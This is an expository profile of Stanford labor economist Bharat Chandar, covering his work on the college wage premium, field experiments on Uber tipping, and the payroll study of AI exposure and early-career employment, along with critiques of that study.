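# The career and research of Bharat Chandar, labor economist at Stanford

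## Education, early jobs and the path to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab

Bharat Chandar is a labor economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab who studies how AI affects work. Chandar is best known for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 working paper with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen. Using American payroll records, the three economists found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The general press covered the finding, and Chandar has since presented it at the Brookings Institution and at meetings of two United Nations agencies, according to Stern Strategy Group, which books Chandar's talks.

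Chandar's earlier work covered social media advertising, tips and ratings at Uber, and the pay gap between college graduates and other workers. Much of it involved separating cause from coincidence, which is also the hard part of the payroll study.

### Chicago, Oracle and Uber

Chandar earned a BA in economics and an MS in statistics at the University of Chicago. Before the doctorate, Chandar worked at the software company Oracle and the ride-hailing company Uber.

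At Oracle, Chandar worked on measuring the causal impact of social media advertising. This is hard because platforms show an advertisement to the people they expect to buy. Suppose a platform shows an advertisement for running shoes to people who are already shopping for shoes, and 4% of them buy a pair. If 3.5% would have bought a pair anyway, the advertisement added half a percentage point. Comparing them with people who did not see the advertisement, 1% of whom bought a pair, would put the effect at three points.

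The comparison between people who saw the advertisement and people who did not is observational. The researchers did not control who saw it, so they have to rule out other causes by argument and analysis. For instance, they might compare only people with similar browsing histories. But they can adjust only for what they can observe, and the platform may have had data they did not.

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a treatment, such as a shoe advertisement, to people or places in their ordinary setting. With enough people in each group, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the group that saw the advertisement then buys noticeably more shoes, the advertisement is the likely reason.

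Chandar spent two years as an economist at Uber, which could run field experiments at low cost and on a huge scale because its whole service ran through an app. He researched how tipping, ratings and nudges (small prompts that steer behavior without changing prices or rules) could promote good service. One study examined tipping on more than 40 million trips. His co-authors were Uri Gneezy of the University of California, San Diego, Ian Muir, a fellow Chicago graduate who had also worked at Uber, and John List, a Chicago professor who pioneered field experiments and had been Uber's chief economist. In UChicago News' *Nearly two-thirds of Uber riders never tip, study finds*, List argued that such experiments show consumer behavior in a way no other method could. With List, Muir and two other economists, Chandar also wrote a 2019 paper, listed in Causal Claims' *Bharat K. Chandar*, on the design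 of cluster-randomized field experiments, which assign whole groups such as cities to treatment or control.

List's enthusiasm needs some qualification. A field experiment on one app, in a few cities over a few weeks, gives strong evidence about that app but much weaker evidence about anything else. Many of the questions labor economists care about most can't be studied by random assignment, because nobody can open colleges to a random half of a generation or give generative AI to a random half of a country's occupations. Most of Chandar's later work is on questions like these.

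### The doctorate and the college wage premium

After Uber, Chandar went to the Stanford Graduate School of Business for a PhD in economics. The tipping paper came out during the PhD, more than two years after Uber introduced tipping in 2017.

Rebecca Diamond, Chris Tonetti and Nick Bloom advised Chandar's dissertation on how wider access to college has slowed the growth of inequality between more- and less-educated workers. The lab summarizes the conclusion in one sentence and gives no figure for the size of the slowdown. A textbook supply-and-demand model of the college wage premium (how much more graduates earn than non-graduates) is enough to show the basic mechanism, though Chandar's own analysis may well have been richer.

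In the textbook model, employers produce output Y with graduates, H, and non-graduates, L:

Y = [a·H^((σ−1)/σ) + b·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The numbers a and b stand for how useful each group is with current technology. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily employers swap one group for the other: if the relative wage of graduates goes up by 1%, employers cut the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by about σ%. Competing employers hire each kind of worker until the wage equals the value of what one more such worker adds. Working out that value for each group and dividing one by the other gives the relative wage:

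wage of graduates ÷ wage of non-graduates = (a/b) × (H/L)^(−1/σ)

The first term represents demand. If new technology makes graduates more useful, a/b goes up and so does their relative wage. The second term represents supply, and its exponent is negative, so having more graduates per non-graduate lowers their relative wage.

If σ = 2 and the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rises by 10%, the relative wage of graduates is multiplied by 1.1^(−1/2), or 0.953, a fall of about 4.7%. If graduates had earned $30 an hour and non-graduates $20, the wage ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.43, and the premium from 50% to 43%. The gap narrows because graduates have more competitors, while non-graduates have become scarcer and more valuable to employers, so wider access to college can raise the pay of people who never go.

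The size of the wage effect depends heavily on σ. The same 10% rise lowers the relative wage by 6.6% when σ is 1.4, but by only 2.4% when σ is 4, because employers who can easily replace one group with the other do not need much of a discount to hire the extra graduates.

Chandar argues in his dissertation that wider access to college slowed the growth of inequality, not that it reversed it, and the model shows how that can happen. If technology alone would raise graduates' relative wage by 2% a year and σ = 2, the ratio of graduates to non-graduates has to grow by about 4% a year to keep the premium constant. If the ratio grows by only 3%, the relative wage still rises by about 0.5% a year. After twenty years it is about 11% higher, compared with 49% if the ratio had not grown. Someone looking only at the wage data would see inequality rising and might conclude that college expansion had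 done nothing. Economists often describe this as a race between education and technology.

The effect is hard to measure in real data because young people are more likely to enroll when graduates are doing well. Supply and demand therefore tend to rise together, and a simple comparison of the two would understate the effect of supply. A researcher needs a change in college access unrelated to demand for graduates, such as a new college that opened for political reasons. Another problem is that if wider access brings in students who differ from earlier graduates, the average pay of both graduates and non-graduates shifts even when no individual's wage has changed.

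The model also assumes that the supply of graduates doesn't affect demand for them, but it may. A large enough supply can make it worthwhile for firms to invest in technology that suits graduates. The premium then falls at first and later recovers, possibly to a higher level than before. In that case the simple formula is about right for the early years but overstates the lasting effect.

In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) attributed the premium's recent stagnation in the United States mainly to slower growth in demand for graduates. This is compatible with the dissertation's claim, since decades of rising supply could have kept the premium lower than it would otherwise have been, even if slower demand growth explains most of the recent flattening. But the flattening alone is poor evidence that rising supply held the premium down.

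### The lab and its methods

Chandar joined the lab after the doctorate, and it now lists Chandar as Research Scholar and Research Director, AI Economics and Policy. On August 19, 2026, Stern Strategy Group's biography still gave Chandar's older title of postdoctoral researcher, at the lab and at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The date of the change is not public. Chandar also writes *What's Next*, a newsletter on AI and economics, and has advised policymakers and business leaders, according to *Bharat Krishnan Chandar*, DLD's speaker profile for a January 2026 conference in Munich.

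The Stanford Digital Economy Lab brings together researchers from economics, computer science and policy to study how digital technology changes the economy. Brynjolfsson, a Stanford professor, directs it, and Chen is a research scientist there. The lab's stated hope is that people will become "more empowered, not displaced" as machines improve. A group with that hope would not go looking for evidence that young workers are losing ground, which makes such a finding slightly more credible.

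Much of the lab's work on jobs relies on records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. The same records feed a public set of AI Economic Indicators. Pulse 2.0's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform* reported that at the launch Brynjolfsson complained of having to rely on anecdotes and lagging data. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, said the records would let researchers follow wages, hiring and career mobility almost as they happen. Payroll records are very large and quickly available. They show who is paid and how much, but not why somebody left or why a firm never filled a post. Any study of AI's effects that relies on them alone is observational.

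A measure of AI exposure scores how far an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with generative AI. Some researchers judge which of an occupation's listed tasks a language model could do or speed up. In the simplest version, an occupation with 20 equally important tasks, 12 of which a model could do or speed up, would score 0.6. These scores go out of date as models improve. Other researchers use records of what people use AI for. Neither kind of score predicts job losses, since a worker whose tasks AI speeds up can end up in more demand or in less.

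The other tool is fixed effects, terms in a regression that absorb whatever is common to one unit or period. For example, one firm might have 900 employees in exposed occupations and 100 in less-exposed ones, then lose a big customer and cut both groups by 10%. A second firm with the opposite mix is doing well and expands both groups by 5%. Across the two firms, exposed jobs fall from 1,000 to 915 and less-exposed jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,035. That looks like a 12-percentage-point gap due to AI, but within each firm both groups changed by the same percentage. A fixed effect for each firm in each month absorbs the effects of the lost customer and the good year, so the estimated effect of exposure correctly drops to zero.

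Fixed effects do not control for causes that specifically affect exposed jobs. If software companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, the cuts fell on exposed jobs within each firm, and the estimate includes them as if AI had caused them.

Other economists have since applied exposure scores to the subject of Chandar's dissertation. Their study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), linked individual wages to the exposure of each person's occupation. After 2022, wages grew more slowly in highly exposed occupations, where graduates are concentrated. By 2026, moving from zero to full exposure was associated with a wage effect of −0.086, or about 8% lower pay if the study used log wages, as is usual. Multiplied by the difference in exposure between graduates and non-graduates, this effect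 accounts for roughly 28% of the fall in the college premium between 2022 and 2026.

The same economists found that relative demand for graduates had shrunk over a sustained period for the first time in a series going back to 1914. In the textbook formula, a/b is falling while H/L may still be rising, and both changes lower the premium. The gap between more- and less-educated workers then narrows partly because employers want graduates less, which is a much less welcome route to equality than wider access to college. The economists describe their result as noncausal. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and other factors must account for about 72% of the fall.

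## Field experiments on tipping at Uber

Before June 2017, Uber riders could tip only in cash. Chandar, List and Muir, who all worked for Uber at the time, helped design a tipping feature for the app and built several field experiments into its launch. Two working papers followed in 2019, one on why people tip and one on how to analyze experiments that treat whole cities.

### The launch

When a trip ended, the driver rated the rider. The app then invited the rider to rate the driver and add a tip, either one of three suggested amounts or one the rider typed in. Drivers could look up their tips later, but they had already submitted their ratings and weren't watching when riders decided, so a rider could leave no tip without any awkwardness.

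*The Drivers of Social Preferences* (Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues, 2019) describes how Uber launched tipping in three stages. Uber introduced it in three randomly chosen cities on June 20, 2017, in half of its US and Canadian markets on July 6, and in the rest on July 17. For 11 days in July, only about half of the markets had tipping.

The researchers also randomly assigned individual riders to three groups. The first had no tipping option. The second could tip, or ignore the request and book another trip. The third had to consider rating and tipping the last trip before booking again. Among riders who could tip, the researchers randomly varied the suggested amounts.

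UChicago News reported that by the time the paper came out, List and Muir had moved to Lyft, Uber's rival, and Muir still held Uber equity.

### Who tipped

The paper's best-known figures come from more than 40 million trips between August 18 and September 14, 2017, after tipping was available in every market. They describe what riders did and don't depend on the random assignment of cities.

Riders tipped on about 16% of trips. When they tipped, they gave an average of $3.11, or 26% of the fare. The average across all trips, including those without a tip, was about $0.50.

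Among riders with at least ten trips in those four weeks, nearly 60% never tipped and 1% always did. If every rider had tipped at random on 16% of trips, only about 17% of those with ten trips would never have tipped (0.84^10 ≈ 0.17), so riders must differ in how likely they are to tip. But the 60% figure reflects only four weeks of tips through the app, and only frequent users, who seem to tip less. Riders tipped on 23.4% of trips that were among their first 15 with Uber, and on only 8.1% of trips from their 275th onward.

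Part of that decline occurs because stingier riders take more trips. To see whether individual riders also change how they tip, the researchers followed new riders who each completed exactly 20 trips within six weeks. These riders tipped less often as they went on, though they gave about the same amount when they did tip. They may have learned that people don't expect tips on Uber the way they do in taxis.

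Some riders who didn't tip may have forgotten to. Lyft found in its own test that reminders soon after a ride raised both the number of tips and their value. The tipping rate is therefore a doubtful measure of generosity, though the Uber paper tends to treat it as one.

To compare the influence of riders and drivers, the researchers split each tip into parts:

tip = constant + rider effect + driver effect + place-and-time effect + remainder

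A rider effect is how much more or less one rider tips than others do, after adjusting for drivers, places and times. In six cities, from Bloomington, Indiana, to Chicago, the standard deviation of rider effects was about three times that of driver effects, so the variance of rider effects was about nine times as large.

Some of the gap is noise. Riders take fewer trips than drivers, so estimates of rider effects are less precise and look more spread out. When the researchers used only effects estimated from 10 to 20 trips, riders still mattered more, but the ratio fell to about two in cities with low tips while staying near three in cities with high tips.

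### Correlations in the trip data

Many of the other findings are correlations. The researchers inferred riders' gender from their first names and found that men tipped on 17% of trips and women on 14.3%. Female drivers received 10% to 12% more in tips than male drivers, a gap that disappeared by age 65. The researchers could adjust for time, place, fare and many other factors, but not for everything that differs between these groups.

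Tips were slightly lower when the pickup was late, but higher when the trip took longer than expected, by 3.6 cents for each standard deviation of delay. The paper suggests that some riders asked for extra stops and tipped for them, which is more plausible than slower driving causing higher tips.

Trips with speeding earned drivers 2.9 cents less in tips than other trips. Even if speeding caused the whole difference, a driver who sped on all 20 trips in a day would lose only 58 cents, so tips gave drivers little reason to slow down. But the phone data measured speeding imperfectly, and measurement error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

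In a correlational analysis, Chandar and colleagues found that riders who met the same driver twice tipped 27% more the second time. The researchers compared each pair's first and second meetings, so the increase can't come from generous riders being more likely to meet a driver again. They also considered whether riders had begun to expect repeat meetings and tipped more to earn better treatment. Such riders should have tipped other drivers more too, but they did not. The researchers concluded that familiarity itself makes people more generous.

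That may be right, but Uber did not assign repeat meetings at random, and the comparison did not control for when and where each trip took place. The estimate also varies a lot. Among pairs who met three times, tips were only 7% higher at the second meeting than at the first, and 23% higher at the third.

### The experiment on suggested tips

The suggested tip amounts were random, so differences in tipping between them show the effect of the suggestions. The main experiment had more than 12 million participants. Each saw one of eight menus, which combined a low option of $1 or $2, a middle option of $3 or $4 and a high option of $5 or $6. In a second experiment, riders saw larger suggestions on trips costing $20 or more.

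| Trips | Suggested tips | Share of trips with a tip | Average tip when given | Average over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | $1, $3, $5 | 16.2% | $2.89 | $0.467 |
| Main experiment | $2, $4, $6 | 14.9% | $3.23 | $0.479 |
| $20 or more | $3, $5, $8 | 19.4% | $4.75 | $0.920 |
| $20 or more | $4, $6, $10 | 18.5% | $5.28 | $0.977 |

In the main experiment, the menu with the highest suggested tips made tips larger but less frequent, and the average tip over all trips rose by only about 2.5%. Most of the effect came from changing the lowest option. Replacing $1 with $2 raised the average nonzero tip by 25 cents but cut the share of trips with a tip by 1.07 percentage points. Apparently some people who would have tipped $1 gave nothing when the lowest option was $2.

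This also means the rise from $2.89 to $3.23 overstates how much more anyone gave. If everyone who stopped tipping would have left $1, removing those tips would by itself raise the average to about $3.05, accounting for roughly half of the increase.

The 2.5% figure, which has become the paper's summary of how little suggestions matter, comes from menus that differed by only a dollar in each position. On trips of $20 or more, moving from the lowest to the highest of the larger menus raised the average tip by about 6%. The difference was larger between the two experiments. On similarly priced trips, riders who saw $2, $3 and $5 tipped $0.811 on average, while those who saw double those amounts ($4, $6 and $10) tipped $0.977, about 20% more.

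### Does privacy explain the difference from taxis?

Suggestions seem to have more influence in taxis. In *Default Tips*, Haggag and Paci (2014) studied over 13 million New York taxi rides using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. According to Chandar and colleagues, that study found that an increase in suggestions similar to their own raised tips by more than 10%. In *Asking for Too Much?*, Hoover (2020) studied a change by one of the city's two main payment vendors, which replaced suggestions of 15%, 20% and 25% with 20%, 25% and 30%, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Hoover found that the change raised tips by about $0.57 a fare.

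The Uber paper's preferred explanation is that suggested tips affect Uber riders less than taxi passengers because riders choose a tip in private, while taxi passengers choose with the driver present. If people take suggestions as a sign of what others expect of them, the suggestions should have less effect when nobody is watching.

The privacy explanation depends on comparing Uber with taxis, which also differ in other ways. The experiment did not test it, because every Uber rider decided on a tip in private. It therefore measured the effect of tip suggestions only when the driver was not watching.

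Tipping is much more common in New York taxis than on Uber. *What Taxi Tips Can Tell Us About Social Norms*, a summary of research on over a billion New York taxi trips, reports that 97% of customers tipped. When nearly everyone tips, a higher suggested tip mostly changes the amount. On Uber, it could also lead riders to give nothing, which offset most of the gain. Haggag and Paci found that higher suggestions also led more taxi passengers to leave no tip by card. Privacy may be one reason so few Uber riders tip, but tipping on Uber was also only weeks old at the time.

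Taxi menus also save passengers from calculating a percentage, which gives them a reason to accept a suggested tip even if it is a bit high. Kwabena Donkor, who carried out the taxi research, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) that people would rather pay $1 than work out 17% of $13.75. Uber's menus were in whole dollars, and riders could type in a different amount without calculating a percentage.

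*The Effects of Tip Recommendations on Customer Tipping, Satisfaction, Repatronage, and Spending* (Alexander, Boone and Lynn, 2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned tip suggestions across 94,571 orders at an app-based laundry pickup and delivery service. Larger suggestions raised tips without making customers less satisfied or less likely to return. Suggestions can therefore work well in an app, although these covered a much wider range ($2 to $10, or 5% to 25%) than those in Uber's main experiment. Privacy probably weakens suggestions somewhat, but the gap between 2.5% and 10% is poor evidence of how much. A direct test would randomly vary whether the driver can see the rider choose.

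### Experiments on whole cities

Randomizing riders also can't show how tipping affects drivers' pay, because drivers in a city compete for the same trips. A driver who completes two $10 trips an hour earns $20 before Uber's commission. Tips of $0.50 a trip raise that to $21. But if the tips attract more drivers, so that each completes only 1.9 trips an hour, hourly earnings fall to $19.95. An experiment that let half of a city's drivers receive tips would miss this drop in trips, because the added competition would take trips from both halves.

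Comparing whole cities avoids the problem. In *Design and Analysis of Cluster-Randomized Field Experiments in Panel Data Settings* (2019), Chandar, Ali Hortaçsu, List, Muir and the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge used the staggered launch of tipping to study its effect on market-wide outcomes. The paper is mainly about method. Experiments on cities are hard to analyze because there are usually few cities to compare, even when many drivers work in them.

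Drivers in one city share the same weather, events and local competition, so their outcomes tend to move together and each additional driver adds less information. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization* lists this loss of information among the main problems with such experiments. A standard formula, the design effect, measures it when clusters are of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

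Here m is the number of drivers in each city, and ρ is the within-city correlation. The correlation is 0 if two drivers from the same city are no more alike than two drivers from different cities, and 1 if all drivers in a city are identical.

With 100 cities of 1,000 drivers each and a correlation of just 0.01 between drivers in the same city, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The 100,000 drivers therefore provide as much information as about 9,100 independent drivers (100,000 / 10.99). The margin of error is about 3.3 times as wide as it would be if the drivers were independent.

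Adding drivers in each city barely raises the effective number of independent drivers, which reaches only about 9,500 with 2,000 drivers per city and can never exceed 10,000 however many are added. Doubling the number of cities to 200 instead raises it to about 18,200. On the same assumptions, the three cities where Uber launched tipping first would be equivalent to only about 270 independent drivers.

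With few cities, even the margin of error is hard to estimate. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* explains that the method economists usually use allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, in this case a city, and assumes only that clusters are independent of each other. The method estimates how much cities vary using only the cities in the experiment. If there are only a handful, it tends to make the margin too narrow, so researchers are more likely to find effects that aren't there.

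The problem is worse when a panel, which follows the same units over time, is short. A city that has one busy day will often have another the next day, so a week of data contains less information than seven unrelated days. *Panel Data and Experimental Design* shows that researchers who overlook this kind of persistence misjudge how large an experiment they need. A short panel also gives them little history for learning what is normal in each city.

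Chandar, Hortaçsu and the other economists used Monte Carlo simulations to compare ways of handling these problems. They repeatedly generated artificial data with a known effect and checked how well each method recovered it. Two methods worked well in most of the settings they tried and were also better at detecting real effects.

One approach is to analyze individual units, such as drivers, with a fixed effect for each, so the estimate depends on how each driver's hours change when Uber introduces tipping.

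The other method is to analyze city averages, weighting each city by its number of drivers. If tipping adds one hour a week per driver in a city of 10,000 drivers and three hours in a town of 100, the unweighted average is two hours. The weighted average is 1.02 hours, which is much closer to the effect on a typical driver. Weighting also keeps small towns, whose averages vary more, from dominating the result.

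The driver-level method and the regression on city averages give the same estimate if the same drivers appear every week and the regression on averages includes a fixed effect for each city. They can differ when drivers come and go. If tipping attracts newcomers who work only a few hours, average hours per driver fall in the city data even if no existing driver works less. The driver-level method excludes this change in the mix of drivers. Its estimate is more useful for questions about existing drivers, while the city-level estimate is more useful for questions about the market as a whole.

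Neither method makes up for how quickly Uber introduced tipping. Only 11 days separated the second stage from the third, so comparing the markets in those two stages can show how drivers first reacted, but not what happened once people had time to join Uber, leave it or change jobs because of tips.

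## The turn to AI and the payroll study of young workers

In an interview summarized in daily.dev's *AI Is Killing the Career Ladder*, Chandar said that using AI tools more and learning what they could do led Chandar to focus on researching their effect on work. Chandar disagreed with economists who thought the subject was already crowded, and in the essay *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) called the mismatch between supply and demand for such research "unlike anything I have seen."

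### A first look, in a survey that was too small

Chandar's first study of AI and employment was a solo 2025 paper, *Tracking Employment Changes in AI-Exposed Jobs*. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Chandar found no major economy-wide disruption in the jobs most exposed to AI. Later figures from the same survey look similar. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

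Those figures cover workers of all ages, but most of the public argument was about young workers. The CPS surveys about 60,000 households a month, but its sample includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. If one month's sample has 36 of them, chance will typically move the count by about 6 (the square root of 36), or 17%. A comparison of two months several years apart combines the error from both, so it is typically off by about 24%, and a real fall of 20% could easily go unnoticed. Chandar told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, that the survey is too imprecise to settle much about such a narrow group.

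The CPS can still pick up changes in broader groups. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used it to study programming-intensive occupations and found that employment growth slowed sharply after the release of ChatGPT, by more than a slowdown in the coders' industries could explain.

### The change of mind

Before the payroll study, Chandar thought AI was having "at most a minimal impact on the labor market," but was very uncertain about its effect on young workers. By October 2025, Chandar still thought the overall effect was small, but believed AI "may have contributed a meaningful amount" to the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

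In the October essay, Chandar asked readers to treat the evidence as a Bayesian would and use it to update their prior beliefs, not replace them. Two people who agree about the study's quality can therefore still disagree about AI if they started with different priors. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI explains a meaningful share of the slowdown, and that the payroll results are three times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. That person should raise their estimate to about 43%. Someone who starts at 5% should raise it only to about 14%.

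Chandar's belief changed as the results accumulated. Chandar and the co-authors first found that employment had fallen among young software developers and customer service workers. They then found the same pattern across exposed occupations generally, and again when they used a different measure of exposure. The pattern also appeared where people used AI to automate work, but not where they used it to help with work, which the team took as a sign that AI might be responsible.

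### How the payroll study works

The records come from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million American workers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise, a company's switch to ADP in 2024 would look like a burst of hiring. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It leans toward large firms, manufacturing and occupations with high AI exposure, and it leaves out firms that closed, which may be why employment grows faster in the sample than in the country as a whole.

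The economists then gave each occupation an exposure score, based mainly on ratings of the extent to which a language model could do its tasks. They ranked the occupations by score and split them into fifths. In Chandar's slides *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), the most exposed jobs include proofreaders, programmers and interpreters, and the least exposed include bus mechanics and power-line installers.

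Finally, they tracked employment in each fifth from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, separately for six age groups. Older workers serve as a check, because a general slump in exposed occupations should have reduced employment among them too.

By June 2026 total employment in the sample had risen about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth about 4%. The data therefore show no mass displacement. Among early-career workers, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11%, while in the other three it rose about 10%. The employment shortfall compares the two:

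(1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) = 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Early-career employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. For every 1,000 early-career workers in those occupations in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026 instead of 1,100. Only 110 of the 210 missing jobs reflect a decline from the 2022 level, and the rest reflect growth that did not happen.

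A graduate who fails to find exposed work and takes a less-exposed job also counts twice in this measure, lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in less-exposed ones. This probably doesn't inflate the figure much, because young workers' 10% growth in less-exposed jobs is within the 5% to 16% range for other age groups in the sample.

The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer junior workers rather than pushing them out faster. Since 2022 workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI as for those in the least exposed.

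### Automation and complementary usage

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by occupational task and by whether Claude does the task for the user (automation) or helps the user do it. Chandar told Thompson that software engineering, auditing and accounting tend toward automation, while complex or managerial work involves more back-and-forth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, complementary usage and total usage into one regression, so each estimate holds the other two constant. Among early-career workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and almost zero for those over 40. Complementary usage had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over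 40.

This is the paper's best evidence about mechanism, since it is hard to see why a general slump would single out occupations where AI is used to automate work. The measure is indirect, however, because Claude classifies the conversations, and someone who asks it to fix a spreadsheet may not be an accountant. With newer usage data, the automation result holds up well, but the pattern for complementary usage is mixed.

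A possible explanation is that language models learn from what people have written down, which overlaps with what new graduates know. Experienced workers rely more on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job. The economists had a language model score job descriptions on how much the work relies on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

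Base pay hardly differed by exposure to AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that falling demand would normally affect wages too. Chandar and his coauthors reply that wages may adjust slowly. Their data also exclude bonuses and equity, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Where 13%, 16% and 19% come from

Earlier versions of the study had smaller headline numbers, but 13%, 16% and 19% come from two different measures and do not form a single series.

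| Headline or comparison | Data through | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Relative decline, adjusted for firm-level shocks |
| 16% | September 2025 | Relative decline, adjusted for firm-level shocks |
| 15% | July 2025 | Employment shortfall, unadjusted |
| 19% | June 2026 | Employment shortfall, unadjusted |

The 13% and 16% come from regressions with fixed effects for each firm in each month, which compare more- and less-exposed jobs within the same company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported the 16%. The 19% is the simple ratio calculated above, and the comparable earlier figure is 15%, so the shortfall has grown by four percentage points in eleven months.

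The economists say they now prefer the simple measure because it requires no modeling choices. That is true, but the simple measure leaves in the firm-level causes that the earlier within-firm measure was built to remove. They have since improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. With the original sample rules, the current data give a within-firm decline of about 5% for the most exposed fifth, less than half the August 2025 estimate. The p-value is 0.26, meaning that estimates at least this far from zero would turn up about a quarter of the time if there were no effect. For the second most exposed fifth, the decline is about 12% and still statistically significant. If exposure to AI were driving the decline, one would expect a larger decline in the most exposed fifth.

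Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose all this. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that the sensitivity of these estimates raises "legitimate questions" about how much AI is responsible. That sensitivity also weakens part of the case for Chandar's change of mind, because the October essay cited the 13% estimate as evidence against economy-wide explanations.

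### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work at Google, think rising interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, and few companies could have reorganized around a chatbot that fast. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, industries that the two consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

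They also show how a hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire and fire nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because as many workers age into it as age out.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, with estimates of how strongly interest rates affect employment in each occupation. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates and has little exposure to AI. In the August version, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points for early-career workers after adjusting for rate sensitivity,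 almost the same as before the adjustment.

That adjustment relies on estimates from rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflect industries that produce goods. They could easily miss what the 2022 increases did to software companies. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and then fallen, which is better evidence.

With firm-level controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet may well be right about 2022 and 2023, but that would not explain the decline since then.

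Chandar and his coauthors found no meaningful change in how fast workers aged out of the youngest group. They saw a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, where people often start before 22. But Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen no more than postings for senior ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, though, partly because AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

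### The decline before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the timing objection. Similarly, in the payroll data, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and then began to fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the fall had undone the pandemic boom and returned exposed jobs to roughly their old relative position. A correction would have ended there, they argue, but the gap fell about 17 points further.

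This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic, but it is weaker evidence that AI is a cause. The first 13 points took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the next 17 took about 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. On average, the decline in exposed jobs was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. AI may have replaced an earlier cause that was fading, or some slower change may have been under way throughout.

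### Education and remote work

Adjusting for education matters most. When the paper first came out, TIME reported that the researchers had been able to rule out changes in education. But in the August 2026 version, adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts a 19-point gap to 6 points, which is not significant.

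AI exposure and education overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their schooling, the smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is better. But if AI hurts them because it can do what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the two estimates as a range, which seems right.

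In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. This split extended to workers as old as 30. Problems specific to graduates can't easily explain this pattern.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Using data from online profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP records, the link with AI remained, but the link with remote work disappeared. Nobody has yet explained the conflict beyond pointing to differences in the data.

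### National surveys and Denmark

The pattern is much fainter in government surveys. In the large, annual American Community Survey, the gap in early-career employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 percentage points for 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the ADP data, the gap for the same period was 13.2 points.

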